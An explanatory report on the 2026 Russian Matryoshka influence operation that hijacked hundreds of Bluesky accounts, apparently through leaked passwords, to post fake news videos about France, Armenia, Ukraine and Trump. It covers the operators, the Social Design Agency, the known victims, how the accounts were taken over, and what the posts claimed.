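# The Russian influence operation that hijacked Bluesky accounts in 2026

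## What are Bluesky, Matryoshka and the Social Design Agency?

In April and May 2026 a Russian influence operation broke into hundreds of accounts on the social network Bluesky and used them to post fake news reports about Ukraine, France and Armenia. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. The accounts belonged to real people, many of them journalists, academics and filmmakers, who did not know what was appearing under their names. Researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina attributed the posts to an operation called Matryoshka and to a Moscow company, the Social Design Agency (SDA).

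### Bluesky and the AT Protocol

Bluesky works much as Twitter did before Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and renamed it X. Users write short public posts, follow one another and repost what they like. Bluesky had 42 million users in May 2026, far fewer than X's nearly 600 million, according to The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda*, a reprinted New York Times article. Much of its growth came within a few months. Alliance4Europe's *Sky’s the Limit* reports 12 million users in October 2024 and close to 28 million by January 2025.

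The burst of new users coincided with the US presidential election in which Musk backed Donald Trump, and the New York Times reporters wrote that Bluesky became a prominent rival to X after that endorsement. *Pro-Russian disinformation makes its Bluesky debut*, a January 2025 AFP report published by FOX 41 Yakima, described many of the newcomers as disillusioned former members of X. Journalists and academics had relied on Twitter more than most people to publicise their work and find sources and colleagues, and many of them also moved to Bluesky. Their presence probably makes Bluesky more attractive to propagandists than its size alone would suggest.

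Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open technical standard for storing accounts and passing posts between computers. It works somewhat like email, where a Gmail user can write to somebody who uses another provider because all providers follow the same rules. Every AT Protocol account sits on a personal data server, which anyone with the skill can run. Bluesky the company hosts most accounts itself, but people whose accounts are hosted elsewhere can read and post on the same network. The company can close accounts on its own servers, but it can only hide those on other servers, not delete them.

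In November 2026, Portal Kombat, a Russian operation separate from Matryoshka, began registering accounts on independent servers with open sign-up and possibly no moderation. IFTAS, an organisation that supports moderators on networks like Bluesky, reported this in its advisory *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026). The intruders of April and May did not need such servers because they used existing accounts.

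### Who watches these operations

A year before the hijackings, Matryoshka was impersonating X users who had never opened a Bluesky account. In *Operation Overload*, Fecher, Warren and colleagues (2026) followed its activity on Bluesky in January and February 2025. They found accounts in the names of moderately well-known people, from political candidates to university staff, promoting right-wing German politics in the weeks before Germany's federal election. Creating these accounts required no stolen passwords, but they lacked the history and followers that come with a hijacked account.

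That study came out of Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, a university team that investigates online deception. Its directors are Darren Linvill, a professor of communication, and Patrick Warren, an economist, who began working together in 2017 and exposed more than three million tweets by Russian trolls. Two outside groups helped with the 2025 work. One is dTeam, a collective of internet monitors that tracks Russian influence operations and worked with Clemson again on the hijackings. The other is Antibot4Navalny, an anonymous group that tracks Russian bots and trolls, mainly on X. One of its leaders said in The World's *Meet Antibot4Navalny* (2024) that the group had operated since November 2023 and that only one person worked on it full time. Outsiders cannot check the members' credentials, but they can check the group's findings, as AFP journalists did early on, publishing jointly with the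 group.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), an international organisation that researches extremism and disinformation, has followed Matryoshka separately. Joseph Bodnar, an ISD researcher who has commented on the campaign, took no part in Clemson's work on the hijackings.

### Matryoshka

Matryoshka is a pro-Kremlin operation that spreads fake news reports under stolen media brands. AFP and Antibot4Navalny described it in January 2024 and named it after the Russian nesting doll. The Finnish software company CheckFirst called it Operation Overload in a longer investigation that June. Microsoft tracks it as Storm-1679 because the company labels emerging groups with "Storm" and a number.

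At first the names referred to slightly different things. AFP and Antibot4Navalny had been looking at accounts on X. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* described those accounts as one part of a larger effort that also used Telegram channels, a network of websites and a stream of emails to newsrooms. Researchers now treat the names as synonyms.

Accounts of when the operation began differ by a year. *An old dog with no new tricks* (Maristany de las Casas, 2026), an ISD investigation, dates its first appearance to 2023. *Operation Overload Impersonates Media to Influence 2024 US Election* (2024), a report by the security company Recorded Future, cites CheckFirst's finding that the operation had been approaching newsrooms since at least August 2023. The New York Times article says it emerged in 2024, which is most likely when the public learned of it. The earlier date is better because it is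 based on traces of the operation's activity.

Its posts follow a recognisable format. A single sentence introduces a false claim, followed by a long row of tagged news or fact-checking organisations; one example that Maristany de las Casas reproduces tags sixteen. An attached short video or image copies the logo and look of a real news outlet. NewsGuard's *The Who and How of Ten Years of Russian Disinformation*, a guide from a company that rates the reliability of news sites, puts the output at about seven fake reports a day. The format changes little from country to country. ISD collected 269 posts on Germany's state and municipal elections of September 2026, and only seven were in German, although most of the outlets they imitated were German.

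The row of tags is part of the operation's unusual practice of asking fact-checkers to check its own fakes. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reported that the operators have added lines such as "Do you think that's true?" to their videos on X and Bluesky. They also send requests by email. CheckFirst found that the operators first place a fake on Telegram, X and websites they control, so that it seems to be circulating widely, and then email links to those copies to journalists and fact-checkers. CheckFirst identified more than 800 research and media organisations that the operators had approached this way by mid-2024. In a later report, CheckFirst counted over 700 further emails and nearly 600 separate fakes since September 2024.

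Recorded Future's analysts see two reasons why a forger would invite newsrooms to expose its fakes. The first is that checking a planted video takes hours that a newsroom could otherwise spend on other Russian disinformation. The second is publicity. A debunk also carries the false claim to people who would never have seen the original post, and an outlet may occasionally fail to spot the fake. Russian news outlets also make use of the fabricated posts, citing them as if the material had originated in the West.

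The analysts reasonably inferred these aims from the operation's choice of recipients, since someone who only wanted to persuade French or German voters would be unlikely to write to 800 newsrooms and research groups. CheckFirst found 250 fact-checks or debunks that mentioned the operation's material, which Recorded Future rated a moderate success for the first months. That count measures how much attention professionals paid to the material, but not whether the public believed it.

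### The Social Design Agency and Doppelgänger

Ilya Gambashidze, a sociologist by training, founded the SDA in 2017, according to Shomrim's *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos*. He had earlier worked as a political strategist for Russian lawmakers and regional politicians, and he still heads the company. Some accounts call the SDA a public relations firm, others an IT company. The Cardiff University report *Little Grey Men* describes it, perhaps most exactly, as a "specialist political technology organisation". In Russia, "political technology" means managing elections and public opinion for a paying client. A sister company, Structura, run by Nikolai Tupikin, works so closely with the SDA that outside researchers tend to treat the two as one. The SDA's Russian initials, ASP, also appear in some English reporting.

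The SDA's most important client is the Presidential Administration, the Russian president's executive office. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) draws on internal chats and documents in which officials of that office oversee the company's projects. The official who appears most often, Sofia Zakharova, deals with funding and once seems to wait for approval from Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have imposed sanctions on the SDA.

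*Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) describes an earlier leak, which showed job titles such as "ideologist", "commentator" and "bot farm operator". Staff worked to quotas, and one project for Germany and France called for 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments on articles. They also received short briefs for comments by invented people, such as a 400-character comment in the voice of a 38-year-old American woman who wants military aid to Ukraine and Israel cut.

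In its internal reports, the SDA also claims 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or roughly 280,000 a day, a rate that only automated accounts could reach. A contractor that depends on state money has a strong incentive to inflate such numbers, so they are better treated as promotional claims than as measurements.

The SDA is best known for Doppelgänger, an operation that copies Western news sites at almost identical web addresses, fills the copies with fake articles and spreads the links through bot accounts on social media. NewsGuard's guide gives the example of a fake Spiegel.eu, which is easily mistaken for the German magazine's real site, Spiegel.de. EU DisinfoLab, a research organisation in Brussels, exposed and named the operation in September 2022. Its investigators found web addresses bought through a Russian registrar and videos made on computers with Russian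 settings, but declined to attribute the operation formally to anyone.

The connection to the company came later, from Western governments and leaks. In a September 2024 court filing, the US government accused the SDA and other Russian companies of spreading propaganda through web addresses that imitated real news organisations. It said they had done so since at least 2022 under the "direction and control" of the Russian Presidential Administration. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* summarises the filing.

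### Why a name does not identify an organisation

A third operation, Storm-1516, often appears in the same reporting. Clemson researchers first publicly identified it in December 2023, according to Media Forensics Hub's *Creative Inquiry*, and Microsoft later named it. The three operations use different methods. Matryoshka puts stolen logos on short videos and images and directs them at newsrooms. Doppelgänger copies whole news websites. Storm-1516 invents a scandal, often with a staged video and a paid actor, plants it on a fake news site and uses a network of X accounts to spread it, sometimes to tens of millions of views.

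Researchers identify an operation by its behaviour. When enough posts, web addresses, formats and posting times match, they give the cluster a name. Attribution, the separate judgement of who employs the people behind it, needs other evidence. One company may run several named operations. Recorded Future (2024) concluded that the SDA was almost certainly running another operation, which its analysts call Operation Undercut, alongside Doppelgänger. That year Recorded Future also tracked Matryoshka as independent of Doppelgänger, but did not rule out an organisational link, partly because bots from one had promoted material from the other.

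The leaked files show how badly labels used by outsiders can fit. *Putin’s “Doppelgängers”* (Lyndell, 2026) describes an SDA folder of press coverage about the work of "the Doppelgänger group". The folder included reposts of a false story that US aid money had bought yachts for President Volodymyr Zelensky, a hoax that Western researchers classify as Storm-1516. It also held reports on Stars of David painted on buildings in Paris, which has nothing to do with cloned websites. The SDA's staff seem to have borrowed the Western name and applied it to much more than its inventors intended.

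Researchers disagree over the 2026 leak in a similar way. The leak includes a report on a false story that Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had bought a villa in Marseille. Laine and colleagues discuss the report among the SDA's project files. In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, gnidaproject, a group of researchers who track Storm-1516, is certain that the Storm-1516 team wrote it. The group says Zakharova shared the report with a contact whom it suspects of ties to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The contact appears only under a pseudonym, so the suspicion rests largely on what he or she discussed. Laine and colleagues themselves warn that many of the files have no clear author, so a document may come from the SDA, the Presidential Administration or somewhere else. The villa report is consistent with the SDA doing much more than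 Doppelgänger, or with several contractors reporting to the same officials.

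## What happened on Bluesky in April and May 2026?

By the end of April 2026, Matryoshka's operators were posting from Bluesky accounts that belonged to the people named on them, whereas the accounts that Fecher and colleagues studied in early 2025 had only used real people's names.

### The course of events

The fake posts came in waves, starting in April, though no public account gives the exact day. The New York Times reported in an article published on 21 May, which The Star reprinted, that the posts had continued until at least the previous week.

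The earliest event with a firm date is the suspension on 28 April of an account belonging to Pamela Wood, a political reporter at The Baltimore Banner. For the next three weeks, Bluesky seems to have dealt with the intrusions mostly out of public view, removing posts and locking accounts until their owners came forward to reset them.

The story reached a wide public on Thursday 21 May, when the New York Times published its report. In a general comment to the newspaper, Bluesky called Russian influence operations "an industrywide problem" and said it put significant resources into detecting and disrupting them. Other outlets repeated the story within a day, including The Independent in *Russia is hacking its way onto social media platform Bluesky* (2026).

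Bluesky's safety team gave a fuller explanation in a post around 27 May, roughly a month after Wood lost access to her account. The team wrote that such actors had hijacked real accounts on other platforms for years, but that it had not seen them try this on Bluesky before. It said that most of the accounts were old and dormant, that the intruders had probably used leaked login details, and that they had not broken into Bluesky's systems. These statements appear in Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (2026), an AFP report of 29 May that also named several more victims.

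One of the fakes was about the attempt on President Trump's life at the White House Correspondents' Association dinner, which The Independent dates to 25 April 2026. Some later summaries have the wrong year. CyberMaterial, a cybersecurity news site, puts the attack in April 2025, which would move the campaign back by a year.

### The known victims

Ben Gilbert, an economist at the Colorado School of Mines, rarely posts on Bluesky, and when he does it is usually about natural resources. In April, a video made to look like a news report appeared on his account. It blamed a shortage of police staff in France on the French government's financial and political support for Ukraine. Gilbert did not know about the video until the New York Times contacted him, and he then deleted the post. Bluesky had evidently not removed it by then, so it may have stayed up for weeks.

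In Wood's case, Bluesky noticed the post before she did. She was on holiday and had not opened the app for a few days when her account published a short video. Its caption claimed that the New York Post had linked Ukraine to the man charged with trying to kill Trump at the correspondents' dinner. The attack had happened at most three days earlier, so the operators had worked quickly. Wood learned of the intrusion when Bluesky suspended her account. She said Bluesky told her little except that somebody might have hacked it. She thought this was the most likely explanation because she had been away and her account was "rather vanilla", mostly links to her own stories.

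Alex Ward, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, wrote on Bluesky that somebody had apparently got into his account and "posted some story about France and Ukraine". By the time AFP reported on the case, the post was gone and Ward had regained control of the account. His description would fit the video on Gilbert's account, but it is too vague to show that both accounts posted the same fake.

Jake Tucker is editorial director of the PC Gaming Show, a showcase for new computer games. He also wrote on Bluesky that his account had been compromised and banned, and that he then "got the account back somehow". There is no record of what the intruders posted there. His wording suggests that a suspension meant to protect the owner could feel like a punishment, and that how to regain access was not obvious to everyone.

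Least is known about the filmmaker Mary Beth McAndrews. Arab News lists her among the victims but does not describe the post or how she learned of the hijacking. The New York Times described an unnamed Hollywood filmmaker whose account had posted an AI-altered video of a Canadian police official criticising President Emmanuel Macron of France. McAndrews may be that filmmaker, but neither report makes the connection, and her profession alone is not enough to attribute the video to her account.

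The New York Times also mentioned a pollster in Texas and an anime artist, again without names or details. AFP found a second Wall Street Journal reporter among the victims but did not name the reporter.

These cases are unlikely to be typical, because journalists chose them, and people with a public profile are easier to find and more likely to announce that they have lost an account. If most of the hijacked accounts were dormant, as Bluesky says, the typical victim had probably stopped using the platform and may still not know what happened. The named cases also leave out a large part of the campaign's subject matter. According to The Star, most of the posts were about France or about Armenia, which was to hold elections in June, but reporters have not traced any posts about Armenia to a named victim.

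### How many accounts and posts?

The most widely repeated figure is "hundreds" of hijacked accounts, which the New York Times attributed to both Bluesky and the Clemson researchers. Darren Linvill of Clemson told AFP that he had personally tracked at least "a couple of hundred" accounts that the Russians had hacked, and he thought the real number was probably far higher. He said he had never seen Russia use hacked accounts on this scale.

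The third figure is the number of posts removed. The Star reported that Bluesky had removed as many as "a couple of thousand" by 21 May, which The Independent rendered as "as many as 2,000". This figure does not show how many accounts were involved, because one account may publish any number of posts.

If the operators had used only two hundred accounts, the 2,000 removed posts would average about ten per account. Yet Gilbert, Wood and Ward are each known to have had only one fake on their accounts. The operators may have used other accounts much more heavily, or controlled many more than Linvill had found. The total may also include posts from accounts that the operators had opened themselves. The published figures do not show which of these explanations is right.

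Bluesky removed 4,907 accounts in 2026 for links to state-backed influence activity, but that total covers more than this campaign and does not separate stolen accounts from fake ones.

The hijackings are hard to count partly because the response to them also removed the evidence. Once Bluesky takes down a post or suspends an account, researchers who have not saved a copy may have nothing left to count. Owners also remove evidence when they delete the posts themselves, as Gilbert did. Other owners never notice the hijacking, particularly if they left Bluesky months ago, so they never report it.

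Outside researchers can see posts but not logins, so they cannot detect an intruder who has the right password but has not yet used the account. Bluesky can examine its login records, but a login with the correct password can look much like the owner's. The company did not give an exact number of hijacked accounts in the statements that the New York Times and AFP quoted.

No one has published a breakdown of the accounts by profession or country either. AFP wrote that many of them belonged to influential Americans, while Bluesky described most as old and dormant. Both can be true, because a well-known person may have an account they rarely use. AFP's "many" could mean thirty accounts or three hundred, and too few victims have been named to narrow it down.

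### Who disclosed what?

There is no serious doubt that the hijackings took place. Bluesky confirmed them, Clemson tracked them, and several owners described what happened to their accounts. Ward and Tucker did so in public posts.

Clemson linked the campaign to Matryoshka and the SDA, and The Independent credits dTeam with helping to establish the SDA link. Bluesky referred to Russian operations and state-backed activity, but did not name the SDA in the passages the two news organisations quoted. The SDA did not respond to the New York Times's request for comment.

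The articles about the campaign rest on fewer independent sources than their number suggests. The Independent relied on the New York Times for its account of the hijackings. ISD's *Russian influence operation hijacks Bluesky accounts to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda* (2026) is a short notice of Joseph Bodnar's interview with AFP and contains no findings of its own. The New York Times and AFP did their own reporting, but both relied heavily on Linvill and Bluesky for the scale of the campaign.

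The best source for checking that scale would be a database of compromised accounts that AFP consulted. An internet monitor who tracks Russian influence operations compiled the database, and a Clemson researcher shared it with AFP. AFP did not name the monitor, who may have been from dTeam, but the description would also fit other groups.

Neither Clemson nor the monitor appears to have released the database. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how many accounts it lists, what evidence each listing is based on, or whether Linvill's couple of hundred accounts are the same ones. Keeping the names private makes sense because some owners may still be using the passwords that let the intruders in. A version without names could still show when the waves began and how large each one was, as long as it gave the date and text of each post.

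## How were the accounts taken over, and why use real ones?

Bluesky's safety team ruled out a breach of the company's systems and said the intruders got in "likely via credentials leaked in data breaches". The statement, carried by Arab News, is the only public explanation from anyone able to examine the login records.

### Leaked passwords

Credential stuffing best fits this description. An attacker takes email addresses and passwords leaked from one service, perhaps a shop or an old forum, and tries them on another. This works when people reuse passwords. Most attempts fail, but software can make so many that even a tiny success rate opens a lot of accounts. The attack does not require a security flaw in the targeted service, because the attacker logs in just as the owner would.

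Dormant accounts are especially vulnerable. People who have stopped using a service rarely go back to change their password, even after hearing that it leaked elsewhere, and they may no longer read the inbox where a login warning would arrive. Bluesky probably has many such accounts because it grew so quickly. In December 2024, its safety team reported that more than 12 million people had joined in a month. Some of them presumably went back to X and forgot they had signed up. Their accounts were about a year and a half old when the hijackings began, which is old for such a young network.

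A unique password protects against credential stuffing, because a password leaked from a shop then works only on the shop account. It does not help an owner who types it into a fake login page or whose computer has malware that copies it. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password, helps in some of those cases. Bluesky's version relies on email, and the security company Rapid7 (2025) pointed out that an intruder who controls the owner's email account can turn it off without the owner knowing. Somebody who used the same password for Bluesky and email could therefore lose both defences at once. Rapid7 still considered two-factor authentication better than no protection, and advised users to set it up on their email account too.

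Bluesky has an interest in placing the fault outside its own systems, and it gave no technical evidence in the passages that AFP quoted. But the choice of victims supports its explanation. An intruder inside Bluesky's servers might have had 42 million accounts to choose from, and would have been unlikely to pick people who had stopped posting. Even a thousand hijacked accounts would be only about one in 42,000, which old leaked passwords explain more easily than a break-in at the company.

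Some owners may have fallen for phishing, in which a message lures people to a fake login page. Bluesky's safety team warned in November 2025 that phishing attempts against its users were increasing. Earlier that year, it had described scammers who sent artists private messages while posing as Bluesky or one of its staff. These tricks only work on people who read their messages, so they would explain the hijacking of active accounts better than that of dormant ones. No owner mentions a reused password or a suspicious message in the remarks published by the New York Times and AFP.

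No outside investigator appears to have published a forensic analysis of the break-ins. A good one would show how many logins failed before one succeeded, where the attempts came from, and whether the owners' details appear in known collections of leaked passwords. It might also establish who broke in. The propagandists may have bought access from a dealer, as Matryoshka's operators seem to have done on X, in which case the person who tried the passwords may have had no interest in politics.

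### From blank profiles to copied people

Russian operators had tried simpler kinds of account on Bluesky more than a year before the hijackings. In the crudest attempt, by Doppelgänger, more than 100 German-language accounts began replying to ordinary users' posts on 17 January 2025. Alliance4Europe, which campaigns for democracy and against disinformation, published a study of the accounts ten days later.

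Its analysts saw the same behaviour in English, French, Polish and Turkish, but concentrated on German because of the approaching federal election. They saved the posts with an offline tool, since no readily available online archive could capture Bluesky at the time, and sorted the operators' methods using DISARM, a public catalogue of influence techniques. The accounts were created within a short period around 12 January, probably with software that creates accounts in bulk. Most had the default profile picture and at most one word of description, and they followed nobody except Bluesky's official account. New accounts have no audience, so the operators replied to posts that already had one. In the analysts' sample, every post they replied to already had at least ten likes, shares or comments.

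The operation published more than 4,900 posts between 17 and 24 January. Two accounts published over 4,300 of them in less than five days, after the operators switched from many quiet accounts to a few very busy ones. The posts attacked Ukraine and the German government, and their pictures came from a set of 14 images. Replies from the quieter accounts rarely drew more than one like or answer, and the busy accounts did no better. After three days, only 33 of the roughly 100 accounts were still online.

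Alliance4Europe's analysts could not count views because Bluesky does not display them, so they judged impact by likes and replies. They also lacked the IP addresses and other technical data that would show who ran the accounts. They rated the link to Doppelgänger as highly likely based on behaviour and subject matter. They suggested that the week might have been a trial run and that the SDA could follow it with more sophisticated work on Bluesky.

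*Russian disinformation campaigns discover Bluesky*, a January 2025 article from the German technology news site heise online, reports that Antibot4Navalny found Matryoshka's operators copying real people's accounts from X, including their genuine posts, and slipping disinformation in between. Anyone who checked such a profile would have found plenty of harmless posts by a real person.

Fecher and colleagues explained that Bluesky suited this method because many people with an established presence on X had not yet opened an account there, so a copy had no original to compete with. It probably also helped that the people copied were only moderately well known. A university employee or a parliamentary candidate carries some authority, but few readers would know whether that person was really on Bluesky. The study came out of a Media Forensics Hub course in which Clemson students investigate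 online deception using publicly available material. The team documented the operators' tactics and the signs it used to recognise the accounts.

Impersonation on Bluesky went well beyond Russian operations. In late November 2024, Alexios Mantzarlis, who directs a security and trust initiative at Cornell Tech, found that 44 of the 100 most-followed named people on Bluesky had at least one duplicate account, according to ABC News' *Bluesky finds with growth comes growing pains — and bots*. Bluesky removed about two thirds of the duplicates within two weeks and set out its impersonation policy in the same period. By May 2025 it was also offering verification badges to notable people, which made copies easier to tell from originals.

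By the second quarter of 2025, Matryoshka's Bluesky accounts were posing as members of the media, with little success. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) sampled roughly 300 accounts across X, Bluesky and TikTok. It found that Bluesky had removed more than 90 per cent of the sampled posts on its platform, and that these posts averaged less than one like each. CheckFirst also found that Bluesky had acted against most of the accounts involved.

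The dates do not quite fit a single team progressing from blank profiles to copies to stolen accounts. The Insider reported Matryoshka's expansion on Bluesky at the end of 2024, before the Doppelgänger accounts appeared, and the two operations may have had separate staff. But both kept losing their new accounts before many people had seen them, which gave the operators good reason to look for older ones.

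### What a stolen account is worth

The simplest advantage of a hijacked account is its age. ISD's analysts used creation dates as one sign that an account belonged to Matryoshka, and Alliance4Europe noticed the Doppelgänger accounts partly because so many had been opened at about the same time. A hijacked account has an unremarkable creation date and a real history. Verification badges do not help against hijacking either, because a badge confirms who owns an account but not who is posting from it.

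Followers probably matter more on Bluesky than on X, where Matryoshka can fake an audience. Maristany de las Casas describes an X profile with two followers and a single post, which had 110,200 views and no comments. This suggests that the operators had bought or generated most of the views. On Bluesky, ISD found no sign in 2025 of bots promoting the operation's posts. An operator without a bot network there needs another way to reach readers, and a hijacked account comes with its owner's followers.

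The owner's name can also make a false claim believable. Rapid7 cites a 2024 case in which an intruder took over the X account of the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. One false post sent the price of Bitcoin up and then sharply down within minutes. An economist in Colorado has far less influence, but his followers have less reason to doubt a video on his page than the same video from a stranger.

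These advantages do not last. An owner who notices the intrusion can delete the post, change the password and warn everybody who saw it, as the Wall Street Journal reporter Alex Ward did. The operator then loses the account, and its followers learn that they have seen Russian propaganda. A dormant account lowers this risk because its owner isn't watching it, but it is also less useful. Its followers may have left Bluesky too, and those who remain may wonder why someone they know is posting about police staffing in France after a year of silence.

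Fake accounts remain cheap by comparison. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies strategic communications for the alliance, regularly buys fake engagement to test how well social networks resist it. In a recent round of tests on seven platforms, more than 30,000 inauthentic accounts delivered over 100,000 units of engagement, and the researchers concluded that such services were still inexpensive and easy to obtain. Fake accounts are also good enough for some purposes. IFTAS believes that Portal Kombat, which uses new accounts on independent servers, wants to spread thousands of copies of the same post so that AI language models absorb them. Such an operation needs volume, and it matters little whether human readers would trust the accounts.

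Matryoshka's fakes depend much more on looking credible, since each one pretends to come from a respected news organisation. So it makes sense that its operators would go to the extra trouble of using real people's accounts, particularly if they could buy access or get it with leaked passwords.

### Did the operators choose their victims?

Darren Linvill of Clemson and Joseph Bodnar of ISD both saw signs that the accounts were chosen deliberately. Linvill told AFP that hackers and propagandists had often used stolen accounts before, but that this campaign "seems more targeted". Bodnar said that Russian operators on X usually hijack "random, obscure accounts with crazy avatars". He told the New York Times that they were "not trying to get someone moderately known or respected". He thought the Bluesky campaign was unusually sophisticated.

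The impersonation accounts of early 2025 give this view some support. For those accounts, Matryoshka's operators chose to copy moderately prominent people, similar to the journalists and professors whose accounts were hijacked in 2026. Bodnar called the hijackings "a logical next step" for an operation that had already stolen logos and cloned voices.

Bluesky described the accounts as mostly dormant, with some active ones among them, which suggests less planning. Someone trying leaked passwords and taking over any account where they worked would probably end up with roughly that mixture. An operator with a list of influential people would surely have preferred those who still posted and had an audience.

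The comparison with X is also weak evidence, because Bluesky has unusually many journalists and academics. Picking old accounts at random would therefore turn up more of them there than on X. Their hijacked accounts are also easier to notice. A researcher who sees a fake news clip under a Wall Street Journal reporter's name will remember it, but the same clip on an unknown person's page may never be recorded.

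The operators do not seem to have matched accounts to messages with much care. Most of the posts concerned France or Armenia, yet many of the account owners were American. Someone choosing accounts for a campaign about France would probably start with French reporters or scholars of French politics. The mismatch is limited evidence, however, because Matryoshka adapts its material poorly everywhere. Its posts about German elections, for example, were mostly in English.

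Both readings can be true if someone selected the accounts after breaking into them. The operators, or a dealer who supplied them, may have tried leaked passwords on a very large number of accounts and kept those with a real name, a respectable profession and a reasonable number of followers. That would leave them with mostly dormant accounts, but with more journalists and professors than a random sample would contain. This explanation fits the published facts better than a list of targets drawn up in advance, because it accounts for both the dormant majority and the victims' standing. It is still a guess, because nobody has shown that such people are overrepresented among the hijacked accounts.

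Testing that would require comparing the hijacked accounts with other Bluesky accounts of similar age and activity. If, for example, journalists and academics owned one in twenty of Bluesky's dormant accounts but half of the hijacked ones, somebody must have selected them. There would be nothing to explain if their share was about the same in both groups. The monitor's database that Clemson shared with AFP could provide the data on hijacked accounts, as long as its compiler had not found them by looking for prominent names.

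Bluesky's login records could show whether the accounts were chosen before or after the break-ins. Failed logins concentrated on a few thousand well-known people would indicate that the intruders worked from a list, rather than trying millions of accounts indiscriminately. The records might also reveal accounts that the intruders entered but never used. If those belonged mainly to obscure people, while the accounts that carried propaganda belonged to respected ones, the operators must have chosen which accounts to use after breaking in.

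### How new was the tactic?

Russian operations, including Matryoshka, had hacked real accounts before, although The New York Times wrote that the strategy "appeared to be" novel. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), a research review, lists "hacked, stolen, or impersonation accounts" among the standard tools, citing Bradshaw and colleagues (2021).

The earliest sign of the practice in Matryoshka dates from its first months. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, studied the operation's accounts on X from September 2023. In *Matriochka* (2024), the agency concluded that most of the accounts in use until February 2024 had probably come from a company that sells them. Some had the seller's name in their usernames only weeks before they began spreading fakes. They had old creation dates, links to people of Asian origin and recent posts promoting cryptocurrency,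 a combination that suggests they had changed owners. VIGINUM thought the operators might have bought their accounts in several batches, and that some might have been stolen.

Stronger evidence came later in 2024 from Alethea, a company that investigates online disinformation. Alethea's *Stormkiller* covers a network of 77 accounts on X, and the analysts suspected that as many as 56 of them had once belonged to legitimate users. Many had stopped posting in 2013 or 2014 and resumed in 2024 to share Matryoshka content. Some had switched from Turkish, Portuguese or Spanish to English, and some profiles listed several names or contradictory genders. Alethea linked the network to Matryoshka with moderate confidence. Its analysts inferred the thefts from these oddities, without the owners' testimony, so 56 is an upper estimate. Even so, a decade of inactivity followed by a change of language is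 hard to explain if the original owner was still in control.

The operators therefore brought their practice of using dormant accounts from X to Bluesky. Bluesky claimed only that the tactic was new to its own service. That is easy to believe because no researcher has reported an earlier case there, though Bluesky could have missed some.

Linvill went further, saying the scale was new to him. His figure of a couple of hundred accounts is several times Alethea's upper estimate for the network it studied on X. The French evidence leaves some doubt about whether the scale was new. VIGINUM recorded at least 90 separate Matryoshka operations on X by mid-2024, each usually run from four to six accounts, many of which the operators reused. That could still amount to a few hundred accounts over the period, and nobody knows how many were stolen.

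The clearest difference from the cases on X is who owned the accounts. A Turkish speaker who abandoned Twitter in 2013 was unlikely to have readers who would recognise the name, and might never learn what had happened to the account. On Bluesky, the operators posted as people whose colleagues, sources and students could be reading, and some of the owners were still using the site and could object.

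## What did the posts claim, and how were the fakes made?

The posts were mostly about France and Armenia, with some about President Trump, but Ukraine was often the real target. The video on Ben Gilbert's account, for example, blamed French police shortages on aid to Ukraine. Nobody has published a count by subject, and journalists have described only a handful of the posts.

### Why these subjects?

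The Star explained Russia's preoccupation with France by noting that, by the spring of 2026, the country was leading European efforts to support Ukraine. The police video presented that support as a cost to French citizens. Viewers who believed the money would otherwise have paid for police at home could accept the argument without liking Russia.

Matryoshka had been attacking President Emmanuel Macron for some time. ISD's *Stolen voices* (2025), a study of posts from the first three months of 2025, found that he was mentioned more often than any other politician. Some of those posts called for his "physical removal" or reported assassination attempts that never happened. Lyndell describes hacked SDA correspondence that includes a June 2024 assignment to produce material discrediting the Paris Olympics, such as guides to protecting oneself from terrorism and infections.

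France will also elect a new president in 2027. In August 2026, French authorities suspected Russia of spreading fake stories about two likely contenders, Raphaël Glucksmann and Édouard Philippe, according to The Straits Times' *France suspects meddling by Russia in run-up to presidential polls, says source* (2026). That effort involved Storm-1516, not Matryoshka. Matryoshka returned to Macron in October, when The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Matryoshka bots accuse France’s Macron of militarism* (2026) described some posts that portrayed him as too warlike and others as dangerously weak. The contradiction probably does the operators little harm, because voters who want less support for Ukraine and voters who want more can each find a reason to dislike him.

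Other fakes attacked Ukraine directly. Nearly a third of the material in ISD's 2025 sample was aimed at weakening NATO countries' support for Ukraine. Some posts claimed that Ukrainian officials had bought mansions with foreign aid, while others accused refugees of arson, theft and cruelty to animals. Arab News reported that many of the hijacked Bluesky accounts also posted anti-Ukrainian material. Ukraine depends on weapons and money from elected governments, so Moscow gains if their voters come to see Ukrainians as corrupt or dangerous. In November, after the Bluesky campaign ended, The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bots launch disinfo campaign* (2026) reported more than ten fake videos and posts about "secret prisons" in which Ukraine supposedly tortures soldiers and foreigners.

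Armenia was a target because its June election could move the former Soviet republic further away from Moscow. Under Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, it had already suspended its participation in Russia's military alliance and passed a law on seeking European Union membership. No reporter has reproduced any of the Armenian posts from Bluesky, so the best evidence of what they contained is indirect. Maristany de las Casas found that most of Matryoshka's later claims about German candidates, including allegations of abuse, corruption and vote-buying, repeated stories from earlier campaigns such as those in Hungary and Armenia.

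The operators may have posted about Armenia from Americans' accounts so that Russian news outlets could quote the posts as Western opinion. Or they may simply have posted the same material everywhere, since ISD found them posting identical content on X, Telegram and Bluesky.

The only post about Trump that journalists have described in detail was the video on Pamela Wood's account, which tied Ukraine to the man charged with trying to kill him. The video did not attack Trump. American help for Ukraine depends heavily on him and his supporters, and the story gave them a personal reason to resent the country.

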